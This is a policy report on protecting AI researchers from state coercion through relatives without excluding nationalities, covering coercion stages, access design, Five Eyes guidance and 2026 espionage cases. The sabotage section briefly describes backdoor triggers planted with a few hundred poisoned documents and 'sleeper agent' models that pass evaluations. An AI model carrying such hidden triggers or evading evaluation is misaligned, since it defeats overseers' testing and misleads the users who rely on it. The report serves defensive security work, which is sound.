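# Defending AI researchers against coercion without excluding nationalities

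## How coercion of an AI researcher works and where a defense can act

Coercion is the use of threats, against a person or their relative, to make that person act against their employer or the country they live in. Intelligence services have long used it on officials and exiles, and AI companies now have reason to worry about it because their staff have access to things that governments want. The most valuable of these are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and the right software and hardware can run the model without its maker's permission or safeguards. Frank Cilluffo, a former US homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs,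 experts warn Congress* (2026).

Keeping people with ties to hostile states out of these companies could lose them a lot of talent. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a 2023 count in which roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Nationality is also a poor guide to who can be coerced through threats to relatives, because that depends on where the relatives live. A naturalized American with parents in an authoritarian state is much more exposed than a citizen of that state whose whole family has emigrated. The alternative is non-exclusionary defenses, which are measures against coercion that do not bar anyone from jobs or access because of nationality.

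### From the approach to the repeated demand

Mira, an invented researcher, works on training methods at an AI company in San Francisco. She left her home country at twenty-two and has since become a US citizen. Her parents, whom she calls on Sundays, still live in the country she left, under a government that jails people with little due process.

Someone working for that government picks her out, which takes little more than a conference program and her social media. In World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*, Mark Trott, who spent over a decade in counterintelligence at the FBI's San Francisco office, says that spies search until they find a target's weak point, and sometimes hire private detectives to learn the target's routine and stage a chance meeting. The next step is the approach, a first contact that need not contain any threat. RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights that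 drew on interviews with 32 experts, describes a common form in which someone lies about who they are and makes an attractive business or academic offer. Mira hears from a consultant who pays well for an hour's conversation about the state of the field.

The threat can arrive quickly, and nobody has to state it. Police visit Mira's parents, and on Sunday her mother repeats a question the officers asked about Mira's work. Her parents are the lever, meaning whatever the coercer threatens or exploits, and they live in a town where neither her employer nor the FBI can do much. This is the main reason coercion through relatives is hard to defend against.

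A coercer can also create a lever. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND center behind the report, describes the method in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). The recruiter starts with a cause or a favor the target is comfortable with and moves her a little past the rules, then a little further. When she balks, he reveals whom she has been helping and threatens to report what she has already done. Mira's paid hour would serve as a first step. By the time of the threat, she would have something to hide from her own company, which would give the coercer a second lever.

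The coercer then makes his demand, and delivery follows when Mira copies, discloses, alters or arranges something. Delivery does not release her, because her parents are still within his reach, she has now committed an offense that he can expose, and nothing binds him to a promise to leave her alone. Each time she complies, refusing the next demand gets harder.

### What a coercer could demand

RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage. Sending two terabytes over a 100-megabit connection takes about 44 hours, long enough for a company that watches its outgoing traffic to notice. Size is less of an obstacle to carrying the weights out, since a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The main obstacle for Mira is a lack of permission to copy the file. RAND points out that most work with weights does not require free access to the whole file, so a company can let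 researchers use a model through interfaces that don't give them the weights. A thief would also need the model's architecture and computers to run it on, but Nevo counts both as minor next to the cost of training.

Research knowledge is easier to take. Mira can memorize an algorithmic insight, a technique or piece of know-how that improves AI systems, and she could share it over dinner on a visit home with no log to record it. But she knows only her own part of the work and forgets details, and the people who debrief her need the skill and the chips to use what she says. She can also leave things out, and the coercer would have trouble telling. Still, what she does share can be used quickly. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, says in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that a thief of chip secrets still has to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations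 are code.

To sabotage a model, Mira would not need to take anything out of the building. She would alter training data or code so that the model fails, or misbehaves when it meets a chosen trigger. The change can be tiny. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, mentioned studies in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger. Testing will not reliably catch the sabotage either. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* recounts that researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that pass evaluations. But Mira needs permission to change the right data or code at the right moment, her change has to get past reviewers, and the change history may well include her name. The coercer gets nothing he can inspect and may wait months to learn whether the sabotage worked.

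Introducing a colleague is the least demanding thing a coercer can ask of Mira. She says which colleague looks after the weight storage, mentions his divorce, and brings a friend to his birthday. She needs no special access and may not break any rule she would recognize. A US case offers an alleged example of such information collected from outside a company. Investigators say that Igor Diu, a Russian man whose arrest the Justice Department announced in November 2026, had profiles of at least three employees of the data-analysis company Palantir, with the names of relatives and notes on each person's weaknesses, according to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees*. No court has tested the allegations yet. A coerced colleague could write much of such a profile from memory, and the coercer could then use it against someone with better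 access, so even an employee with no access to the weights may be worth threatening.

### The coerced insider

An insider is a person with authorized access who could misuse it. The US government's definition, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), covers harm that the insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". Mira fits this definition awkwardly, because she knows what she is doing but does not want to do it.

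RAND distinguishes extortion from bribery, from persuasion, and from planting a candidate whom a hostile service trained before the company hired him. The distinction matters because the same defense affects these people differently. An engineer who sells secrets gains from each sale, and one who acts from conviction thinks he is doing right, so neither has a reason to call a confidential hotline. Mira is worse off after every delivery and may badly want help, provided that asking for it does not endanger her parents or end her career. Harsher punishment gives the engineer who sells secrets a reason to turn the money down, but Mira already faces a threat she fears more than prison, so a longer sentence mainly gives her a reason to stay silent.

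Nevo thinks the great majority of employees would comply rather than see relatives jailed or tortured. This is one expert's judgment, not based on a survey, but if it is even roughly right, a company cannot protect itself by hiring people of good character.

In practice the types overlap. Someone who took money in March may be acting under blackmail by June. Someone who believes she is helping a journalist is not being coerced until the journalist turns out to be an intelligence officer. A bribed employee who is caught has good reason to claim that somebody threatened his mother. A company that treats coerced staff more gently has to decide whom to believe, and it usually can't check what happened in a police station abroad.

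### Where each defense acts

The defenses differ in which step of Mira's story they are meant to interrupt.

| Step | Defense | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Outreach to staff, and defensive briefings: warnings about how hostile services operate and how to respond | Mira, or a colleague, recognizes the consultant and reports him |
| Threat | Family support, such as advice, emergency money or diplomatic contacts | The lever weakens, as far as anyone can weaken it from abroad |
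| Demand | No-fault reporting: reporting an event does not itself lead to punishment, within stated limits | Mira can tell the company before she complies |
| Delivery | Access design, including dual authorization (two people must approve a sensitive action); duress signals, covert signs such as an alternative password | Mira cannot complete the act alone, or others learn that she is acting under threat |
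| Repeated demands | Amnesty: a promise to punish past wrongdoing less, or not at all, if the person discloses it | Mira's earlier compliance stops being a second lever |

Briefings have the advantage of also reaching the people around the target. Nevo says that colleagues usually suspect something in such cases and that a great deal depends on whether they report it. He says there is plenty of evidence for this but names none in the interview.

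Family support, no-fault reporting and amnesty all depend on Mira speaking up. The great advantage of access design is that it can work even if she stays silent, and Nevo's calculation shows why companies should want it. Suppose fifty employees can read the full weights and the chief executive is 98 percent sure of each. The chance that all fifty hold firm is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so a leak is more likely than not. This assumes the fifty are independent, which may not hold under coercion, since a state that can reach one emigrant's parents can often reach another's. A rule requiring two people is also weaker if the same state can pressure both.

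Access design also can't stop Mira from revealing what she remembers or whom she knows, and it stops sabotage only where a second person really examines the change. It might deter a coercer from targeting her at all, if the coercer knows in advance that she cannot deliver. Trott says that intelligence services drop people who can no longer get at anything useful. But they might not believe a company's public claim that its researchers lack such access, and they could still ask her for introductions.

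### Non-exclusionary, nationality-neutral and risk-based measures

A non-exclusionary measure doesn't bar people by nationality, but it may still single them out. If a company briefs only its Chinese and Iranian staff about threats to relatives, some of them will feel accused. A nationality-neutral measure, such as a two-person rule for copying weights, applies equally to everyone in the same role. People who object to nationality bans often use these terms interchangeably. Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at UC San Diego, asks for "race and nationality neutral policies" in the Los Angeles Times' *How China created a spy network in California. 'They will try anything'* (2026). He thinks company security used to be far too lax, but fears that a witch hunt would now drive innocent scientists to China.

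Risk-based vetting screens people according to what they can access. An article in Just Security proposes light checks for most staff, a closer review for those who query unreleased models, and the most rigorous review for the few who could move raw weights. The proposal is modeled on US arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not prohibit access. For certain transfers, those rules let a company screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries: regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

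Such a rule can apply to everyone in a role and still affect some people more than others. Mira has to declare her Sunday calls with her parents, while her colleague from Ohio has nothing to declare. The company has a real reason to ask, because a coercer would start with those calls. Bill Priestap, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, says in Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024) that ties to some countries can leave a person open to exploitation even if they mean the company no harm. But if Mira loses her access because she answered honestly, the company has excluded her without mentioning nationality, and her colleagues will have learned to say as little as possible about their families. Family support and no-fault reporting depend on those colleagues being willing to talk.

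### How much evidence there is

There is very little public evidence of anyone coercing AI company staff through their relatives. Axios's list of threats to AI developers includes employees pressured into spying by authoritarian home countries, but gives no example. RAND's examples of extortion are Russia's alleged threats to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers and China's reported intimidation of exiles. Lohn comes closer, writing that the Chinese Communist Party has "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to China. He cites Operation Fox Hunt, Beijing's campaign to bring back people it wants from abroad, as the coercive part, but this concerns where researchers live and work, not theft from an employer.

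The named espionage cases mostly show motives other than coercion. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets, had an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. A letter from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) reports the Justice Department's view that Chinese policies to promote the AI industry motivated him. Tromblay (2025) likewise blames recruitment programs for leading engineers to pass on trade secrets. At Twitter, Ahmad Abouammo passed data on Saudi Arabia's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars, prosecutors said, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The Diu case does involve fear. According to the Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'* (2026), a Justice Department official called the alleged conduct an attempt at intimidation, but the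 published allegations don't include a threat against a relative to obtain secrets.

Court cases are a skewed sample because they omit researchers who give in quietly and those who refuse and tell nobody. Some American technology giants have also worked against FBI investigations for fear of scandal, according to Omni's *Kinas spioner har länge jagat ny teknik i Silicon Valley*, a summary of a Washington Post article. Holden Triplett, a former FBI official, told the San Francisco Standard that spies usually go uncaught and that companies keep quiet about the ones they catch. He may well be right, but he co-founded Trenchcoat Advisors, the consultancy that Priestap now runs, which sells advice on this threat.

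## Britain's Secure Innovation guidance and its Five Eyes versions

The British government's Secure Innovation campaign explains to young technology companies how to protect a product, and the knowledge behind it, from foreign states, rivals and criminals. It is a free, basic version of the advice on foreign spies that consultancies like Trenchcoat Advisors sell. The campaign is mainly for companies without classified contracts, which a government has few ways to reach.

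Organizations that do classified work have to deal with security officials. US universities cleared for such work, for example, must report suspicious contacts to the government, according to *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. An AI start-up without classified work has no such duty, and its founders may never have met anyone from a security service. Neil Ashdown and Natasha Buckley write in *Securing Innovation in an Epoch of Geopolitical Competition*, a commentary for the London defense think tank RUSI, that many British start-ups and university spinouts lack established links with the security services. INSA (2025), a US association for the intelligence profession, warned that foreign governments increasingly use spies and hackers to get at sensitive inventions developed outside classified programs.

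The British government therefore spreads its advice partly through organizations that start-ups already know. In its *Guidance*, NSSIF, a government investment fund, refers start-ups and investors to the agencies behind the campaign. ARIA, a public research funder, passes on an extract, *Secure Innovation & Trusted Research Guidance*.

### From one country to five

Two British agencies published the first version in May 2021: the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. The NCSC said they had consulted emerging technology companies while developing it. In March 2023 the government replaced the second agency with the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic security service, MI5.

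NPSA and NCSC released a revised version of the guidance on October 17, 2023, with a Quick Start Guide for founders who know little about security. The same day, the FBI and the Hoover Institution hosted the heads of the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, at an event in California. The agency heads released five shared principles for technology companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Warn Deep Tech Start-Ups Against Nation-State Threats* (2023).

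The alliance turned these principles into a joint campaign in October 2024, with a version for each country. Andrew Hampton, the head of New Zealand's Security Intelligence Service, told RNZ (2024) that a small number of foreign states were trying to steal emerging technologies, in person and remotely. The Government of Canada's *Secure Innovation* is also for researchers and university leaders, so it reaches some people who will later work at AI companies.

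The British campaign is still running. NPSA's *Secure Innovation* page was live in July 2026, although the main booklet dates from October 2023. The Americans have archived the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation* web page and no longer update it, but the guidance is still available on the center's *Resources* page in files dated October 2024. That page also has newer bulletins on other threats, including one written with Canadian intelligence that warns start-ups about international pitch competitions. ODNI, the center's parent office, announced that bulletin in September 2025.

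### What a small company should do

*Secure Innovation*, the British booklet from NPSA and NCSC, follows the five principles in roughly the order a young company would need them. After describing the threats, it advises founders to make one board member responsible for security and to list the assets the company could not survive without, which may include people and knowledge. It then advises them to work out what threatens each asset, how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. It recommends putting a physical or virtual barrier around the critical assets and admitting only people who need access. It also recommends basic IT security, such as firewalls, multi-factor authentication and a way to wipe a lost phone.

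The third principle is to build security into products from the start and keep track of intellectual property. The fourth covers partners and investors. Before sharing anything, founders should ask why they are collaborating, with whom, what they will share and how they will protect it. As a warning, the booklet describes a British engineering company that gave training and technology to a foreign buyer before the sale closed. The buyer never completed the purchase, and the company faced administration, a British insolvency procedure.

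Most of the advice on staff comes last, under growth. A company that is hiring should screen candidates, train people from their first day and give extra support to those in riskier roles. It should prepare an incident plan and watch for unexpected behavior by staff and on its network. NPSA and NCSC explain that a growing company may no longer be able to rely mainly on personal relationships for trust. Trusted people can still be coerced, though, and an AI start-up's first ten researchers may know more about its methods than anyone hired later. The start-up could overlook that risk if it took the guidance to mean that it needn't worry about them.

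### Insiders, travel and whom to call

None of the booklet's case studies involves coercion. An employee of a US agrochemical company allegedly talked to Chinese officials about jobs for two years before copying his employer's files. A Chinese wind-turbine maker recruited someone at a US company to copy source code, and the US company lost over $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs. In 2020, criminals offered a Tesla employee money to install malware, but the plan failed because the employee reported it.

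The booklet has no advice for someone whose relatives are under threat. It mentions repression only as a use for stolen technology, since a state might take a company's product to "target, harm, and repress their own people". It doesn't mention that a state might repress someone's family to get the product.

Two of its recommendations could still help someone like Mira. Companies should make reporting routine and handle concerns "without apportioning blame". They should also find out why an employee's behavior has changed and respond supportively, so a manager who notices that Mira's work has suffered might ask her about it before she complies. However, the guidance makes no promise to someone who has already handed something over. If Mira has taken the consultant's money, she can't tell from this wording whether she would lose her job for reporting him.

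The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024), a companion to the American version, comes somewhat closer to addressing coercion. The center warns that Chinese law can compel Chinese citizens who work at foreign companies' facilities in China to assist the intelligence services. In its example, the Chinese intelligence officer Yanjun Xu recruited employees at a French aerospace company's factory in China and directed one to install malware on a visiting French manager's laptop. But the advice that follows is to study local laws, vet partners and share less data when doing business abroad. It does not cover an employee in San Francisco whose parents live in China.

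A second scenario, a composite supplied by the British agencies, begins much like Mira's story. At a conference abroad, another delegate asks an employee increasingly probing questions about her company's technology. She is then contacted on a networking site and offered paid travel. She ends up stealing documents and datasets for three years. The scenario leaves out why she agreed and whether she ever wanted to stop, although an employee in her position would most need help at that point.

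The travel precautions mostly protect devices and data. The center advises staff to consider using temporary phones and laptops, to encrypt what they carry and to remove files they don't need. It also recommends briefing travelers before they leave and debriefing them afterwards about suspicious activity. A debriefing would give Mira a chance to mention a visit from the police, but only if the company holds one after family trips as well as business trips and asks about more than her laptop.

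The British and American booklets differ most on whom to call. The British booklet says a company's incident plan should include the numbers of people who can help identify an incident, such as the web host, IT support or the insurer, and that the company should know when it has to inform the data-protection regulator. It gives no police or security-service number for an employee who has been approached by a spy. The American booklet gives the FBI's telephone number and tip site, and advises companies to get to know their local field office before anything happens. The American advice is better, but neither booklet explains what a caller in Mira's position could expect.

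Both countries include nationality and immigration status among the checks a company might run on candidates, but don't explain what to do with the results. NPSA's *State Threats in Emerging Technologies* (2024) adds that Russia and China can compel their citizens by law to work with intelligence agencies, "willingly or not". A founder who reads the guidance and this paper could easily decide to stop hiring Chinese and Russian citizens, which would not exclude Mira, a US citizen. Neither document advises this, but they give him a reason to distrust these people and very little that would help them.

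### The American bulletin on academia

Safeguarding Academia, the August 2025 bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, is more direct. It lists coercion of students and faculty among the methods that foreign adversaries use to get research, and warns that these adversaries can coerce insiders into obtaining it for them. It also says its concern is China's government, not Chinese people or Chinese Americans, whom it describes as frequent victims. The distinction matters for a campaign that needs these people to come forward.

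The bulletin gives an example of a threat against relatives. In April 2024, a US court sentenced a Chinese student at a Boston music college to nine months in prison for stalking and threatening another Chinese student, who had put up fliers supporting democracy. He threatened to cut off her hands, and to report her to China's security services so that they could target her family. The center presents this as transnational repression, a state's intimidation or punishment of people abroad. He wanted to silence her, though, and did not ask for research. The case shows that such a threat can come from a fellow student, but not that anyone has obtained laboratory secrets this way.

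The bulletin's examples of approaches are useful for AI researchers too. In one, a South Korean consulting firm that advertised for US semiconductor experts, at upwards of $300 an hour, turned out to be a front for China's army. Mira's consultant would look much the same. The bulletin tells readers to report such contacts to campus police, a research security office or the FBI. For a student whose family has been threatened, it only points to an FBI document on foreign influence in universities.

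### The questionnaire and the subsidized reviews

Companies can also fill in a free online questionnaire, which the agencies designed for technology organizations with up to 50 employees. It has 25 questions, takes five to ten minutes and produces a list of actions suited to the company, according to Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan*. In October 2024, Computer Weekly reported the NCSC's claim that over 500 organizations had used the campaign to draw up action plans.

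The government also subsidises professional security reviews for companies. A review costs £3,000, of which the company pays £500, according to Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*. Applicants must be UK companies with fewer than 250 people, working in a qualifying field such as AI. The company chooses a reviewer from an approved list, prepares an action plan and receives a site visit and a confidential report, which a few officials can also see. The review covers security governance and culture, risk management, cyber security, suppliers and partners, and incident management. Coercion of staff could come up under several of these topics, but none is specifically about personnel security.

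The scheme began with a pilot in 2023 and opened fully on July 10, 2025, according to Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement*. The first full round had 500 places. The current round has over 300 and accepts applications until January 31, 2027. The government plans to support up to 1,000 organizations in total by 2029. These figures are for places on offer, and Innovate UK does not give how many reviews companies have completed.

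### Whether companies act on the advice

There is little evidence that they do. The best figures come from the pilot. *Launch of the Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme*, by techUK, the industry's trade association, reports that after their reviews 98 percent of participants felt they knew enough to identify the threats to their business, and 89 percent thought the £500 was good value. These figures measure how participants felt, and the participants had volunteered and paid. techUK gives no figure for how many felt the same beforehand. Business West quotes one company on the improvements it intends to make. The Tesla employee reported the bribe in 2020, the year before the guidance existed.

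The government may have better evidence, because each reviewer returns after six months to see what has improved, and Innovate UK lists assessing "behavioural change" among its reasons for collecting data. No results from these visits appear to be public. Companies do not have to follow the reviewer's advice, and Innovate UK issues no certificate because it does not check whether they have done so.

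Ashdown and Buckley doubt that general warnings will change the behavior of companies that lack a mature security function. They think companies in a competitive market are unlikely to spend on security until the consequences of neglecting it are immediate and unavoidable. They welcome the subsidized reviews but point out that responsibility still falls on the company. The British government has more power when a deal comes under its investment-screening law, because it can make approval conditional on better security, including personnel security and vetting. It can't impose such conditions on a start-up that is only hiring researchers.

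### Start-up advice at a frontier AI company

Large AI companies fall outside much of the scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic are far over the 250-person limit for a review, and neither needs the booklet's basic advice on things like firewalls. The American scenarios contain technical advice that suits them better, such as watching for large downloads and regularly removing access that people no longer need. Both measures would make it harder for Mira to take model weights, whatever her reasons. Neither the British booklet nor the American scenarios recommend a two-person rule.

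A bigger problem is that Secure Innovation is written for founders and leaders, so a coerced researcher sees only what her employer decides to pass on. Her employer would have to add the parts she needs: a statement that hostile states sometimes threaten relatives, the name of someone to call at any hour, and an honest account of what happens to a person who has already complied. Every employee could receive the same page, whatever their nationality. The page would cost very little to produce, but its credibility would depend on the company's record of keeping its promises.

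## Spy briefings and approach reports at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all warned their staff about spies in 2026. Public information about these warnings comes mostly from people who described them to newspapers, so it may leave out a good deal.

OpenAI's training is the best documented. In one scenario, a spy befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, where both have brought a child, and asks about work during small talk. According to Mint, OpenAI also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transit, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited the cleaners. Some sessions cover honey traps, in which an agent uses sex or romance to get close to a target. Staff hear about a US diplomat in Russia who turned away a blonde woman with champagne at his hotel room. The spies then sent a redheaded woman, followed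 by a young man.

Anthropic and Google staff have heard similar warnings. Advice at the three companies ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, according to *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the news agency IANS's summary of The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (2026).

Some companies also discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. This would be a poor rule because it would deny people opportunities based on their sex and marital status, and a blackmailer has more leverage over a married man. Women can be targets too. The Los Angeles Times' *Sex and secrets* describes how East Germany's "Romeo" operation used male agents to seduce female civil servants, secretaries and interpreters who handled government secrets. The article also describes how Soviet intelligence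 blackmailed John Vassall, a British Admiralty clerk in Moscow, into passing on naval secrets in the 1950s, using photographs of him having sex with men.

### The woman at the gym

Earlier in 2026, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at an Equinox gym in New York. She said she came from a small California town near his hometown and, according to the Italian news site Key4biz, that she shared his love of climbing. IANS reports that she later suggested lunch near his hotel, while Key4biz reports that he turned down dinner and then met her again near the hotel the next day. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy.

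A second person confirmed the engineer's account to The New York Times. This supports his story, but not necessarily Google's judgment of the woman, and IANS does not give the grounds for that judgment. She could have taken the details about the town and the climbing from his social media, or they could have been true.

This was an easy case for a reporting channel because, as far as the accounts show, the engineer had done nothing he needed to hide and nobody had threatened him. A channel also has to work for a married employee who slept with the stranger and told her something about work, and for Mira, who took the consultant's money before the police visited her parents.

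### What a reporting channel should do

The report should go to a named person in a small team that staff can reach at any hour without going through a manager. The engineer went to Google's security team, which makes sense for someone suspicious of a stranger, but an employee with something to confess may be more reluctant to go there. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation, that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. If the same people take the calls, Mira may reasonably worry that calling them will open a case against her.

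Whoever takes Mira's call should therefore have no power to discipline her, and should tell her before she starts what he can keep confidential and what he must pass on. If someone is copying model weights, for example, the investigators need to know that night. A company might also promise immunity to people who report, but he should explain these limits even if it doesn't.

Staff should know how to reach the team before they need its help. The military historian Nigel West told the Los Angeles Times about a civil servant who gave high-level NATO documents to an East German spy over 12 years. When she had doubts and wanted to consult a priest, the spy had someone pose as one and hear her confession. A coercer who learns that Mira wants to confide in someone could likewise arrange a fake call from "company security".

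While the employee still remembers the encounter, the person on duty should write down when and where it happened, how the stranger started the conversation, what contact details they gave, what they asked and what the employee told them. In the gym case, the most useful detail may be that the woman knew which hotel the engineer was staying at. If he hadn't told her, Google would want to find out how she knew.

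The record of an approach should describe what the stranger did and leave out guesses based on her looks. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware*, an October 2025 article about honey traps in the technology industry, reproduced an online joke about billionaires marrying Asian women. If a company's briefings reflect that attitude, it will collect reports about Chinese women who have done nothing unusual, and its Chinese employees will notice. Some of those employees may already be afraid to report anything about themselves.

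A file of employees' affairs and mistakes would be useful to a blackmailer, so only a few people should be able to open it, and the system should log each time they do. The employee's manager usually doesn't need to see it, and analysts who compare reports mostly don't need names. If three engineers each report meeting a woman who tells the same story about her hometown, the security team can warn everyone about the story without naming the engineers. A report about a senior executive should go to a designated board member, because a security chief can't easily investigate his own boss.

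The company should also decide in advance when it will call the police, since its executives may have reasons not to. *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) describes a case from the late 1980s in which the FBI caught a suspected Chinese operative trying to fly to Beijing with a smuggled computer disk. He worked at a company doing classified research. According to a former agent on the case, the company declined to help with the prosecution because it "didn't want the bad press".

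A sensible rule would have the company call the FBI at once if there is a threat of violence in the United States or evidence that someone has taken secrets, and within a few days if an approach looks like the work of a foreign service. Threats to relatives abroad need more care, because the coercer might punish the relatives if he notices an investigation. Mira should be able to explain what she fears before the company calls anyone, although she can't have a veto when the weights are at risk. She should also be free to call the FBI herself.

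The Google engineer did hear back, which is the most encouraging part of his story. An employee who reports an approach should get an acknowledgment within a day, with instructions for what to do if the stranger writes again. Later the team should tell the employee what it concluded and how sure it is. Often it will conclude that the stranger was harmless, or be unable to tell. It should still say so and thank the employee, who may otherwise not report the next approach.

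### Why suspected honey traps nearly doubled

A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled over the past year, according to IANS. Key4biz adds that many of the attempts involved staff in the AI division. Neither account gives the number of cases, so the increase could have been from five to nine or from 100 to 190.

The count also depends on what employees choose to report. If spies approach 100 employees every year, and 20 of them report it one year and 38 the next, the number of suspected cases nearly doubles although the number of approaches has not changed. Employees had reason to report more, because Google gave its staff new advice in 2026 and the press had been writing about honey traps since at least the previous autumn. Someone who would once have put a strange conversation down to luck might now call security. Fast hiring would also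 raise the count, even if each employee were no more likely to meet a spy.

Attempts may well have risen too, because AI secrets have become more valuable. The numbers of reports and identified cases can move in opposite directions. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security at contractors and universities cleared for classified work. In fiscal 2025 it identified about 2,900 incidents of foreigners seeking sensitive information or technology, roughly 7 percent more than in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell by almost a third, from about 32,000 to just over 22,000.

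Google could better understand the increase in reports by dividing the count by its number of AI staff and checking when the reported encounters took place. If many of the new reports describe old encounters, at least part of the increase comes from staff reporting more of their encounters. Google should not penalize a department for a higher count, since managers would then have a reason to discourage reports.

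### Whether anyone warned Jensen Huang

The company briefings go to large groups of likely targets. A defensive briefing can also warn one known target about a particular person. The case of Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, raised the question of whether anyone had given him such a warning.

On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a woman close to him but not related to him, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company and major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he acknowledged the affair on November 8 and resigned on November 12, after the Times reported an alleged second affair, with an Nvidia executive, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President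 Trump lobbied it.

US officials appear to have had suspicions for months. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote a confidential memo about Alice Huang on March 30, according to GeekWeek's *Odkrycia naukowe jako broń. Szpiedzy od wieków polują na wynalazki*. Advisers told Trump about the intelligence findings at least twice, and he opposed intervening. Dorfman and Cadell cite reporting that Trump withheld the information for a year because he feared harming Nvidia. GeekWeek writes that the government never warned Jensen Huang. Dorfman and Cadell wrote in November that it was unclear whether he knew about the government's suspicions, or since when.

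Jensen Huang told House committee leaders in a written statement on December 1 that he did not believe the accused woman was a spy. Trump had earlier relayed a slightly different denial, that Huang had "absolutely no idea" she was one. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", and Nvidia said it had found no information suggesting that anyone shared company secrets with China. GeekWeek reported that the evidence congressional staff saw left doubts about whether a foreign service had directed the events around Nvidia.

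If the suspicion was right, a warning in March would have given him seven months to end the relationship before the story broke. Officials can have good reasons to wait, because a target may tell the suspect or a warning may expose the source. Fear of hurting a company's share price is a bad reason to wait, since the company is worse off if its chief executive keeps seeing a spy.

Someone in Mira's position can't count on a warning either. According to IANS, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed US agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, including by helping to vet staff. An agreement to warn employees targeted by a foreign service would help Mira more than that would.

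### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, is charged with one count of intercepting oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, and faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. The court released him on a $1 million bond in late November, and prosecutors asked it to revoke his release.

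Prosecutors allege that on about September 28 former OpenAI engineer Alfozan hid a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room. They say his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings and that he was in contact with the Saudi communications minister, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer and say there is no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

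The two sides also disagree about what Alfozan's family ties mean. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi military booked flights out of the United States for his wife and baby. Alfozan's lawyer says the man is the wife's brother-in-law. A company that screens staff for foreign contacts would often face the same difficulty, because a relative who works for a foreign government is both a tie to that state and an ordinary family member.

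In the press accounts, neither side suggests that anyone coerced Alfozan, and a briefing about approaches from strangers would not have prevented what prosecutors describe. OpenAI found the device during a routine check two days after he allegedly installed it, and told the FBI. RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem* reports that the company said it had used its own AI models to work out that an employee had planted the device. Room checks don't single out any nationality, since they catch a device whoever put it there. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and a company that grew wary of Saudi applicants because of him would be relying on one unproven case.

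### Whether briefings change what people do

Neither Mint nor IANS gives figures on whether the companies' training works. Public cases can't show whether it works either, since failed approaches rarely become known. The public knows about the woman at the gym only because the engineer spoke to a reporter.

A company could measure the effect of briefings by briefing a random half of its teams in spring and the rest in autumn. In summer, actors would approach staff from both halves at conferences. The company would compare how many people reported the actor, how quickly they did so and how much they had told him. Staff would need to know that such tests take place, and no test should involve a fake romance or a fake threat to anyone's family. Companies already test staff with fake phishing emails, but the results would not carry over well because clicking a link takes a second, while a spy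 can build a relationship over months.

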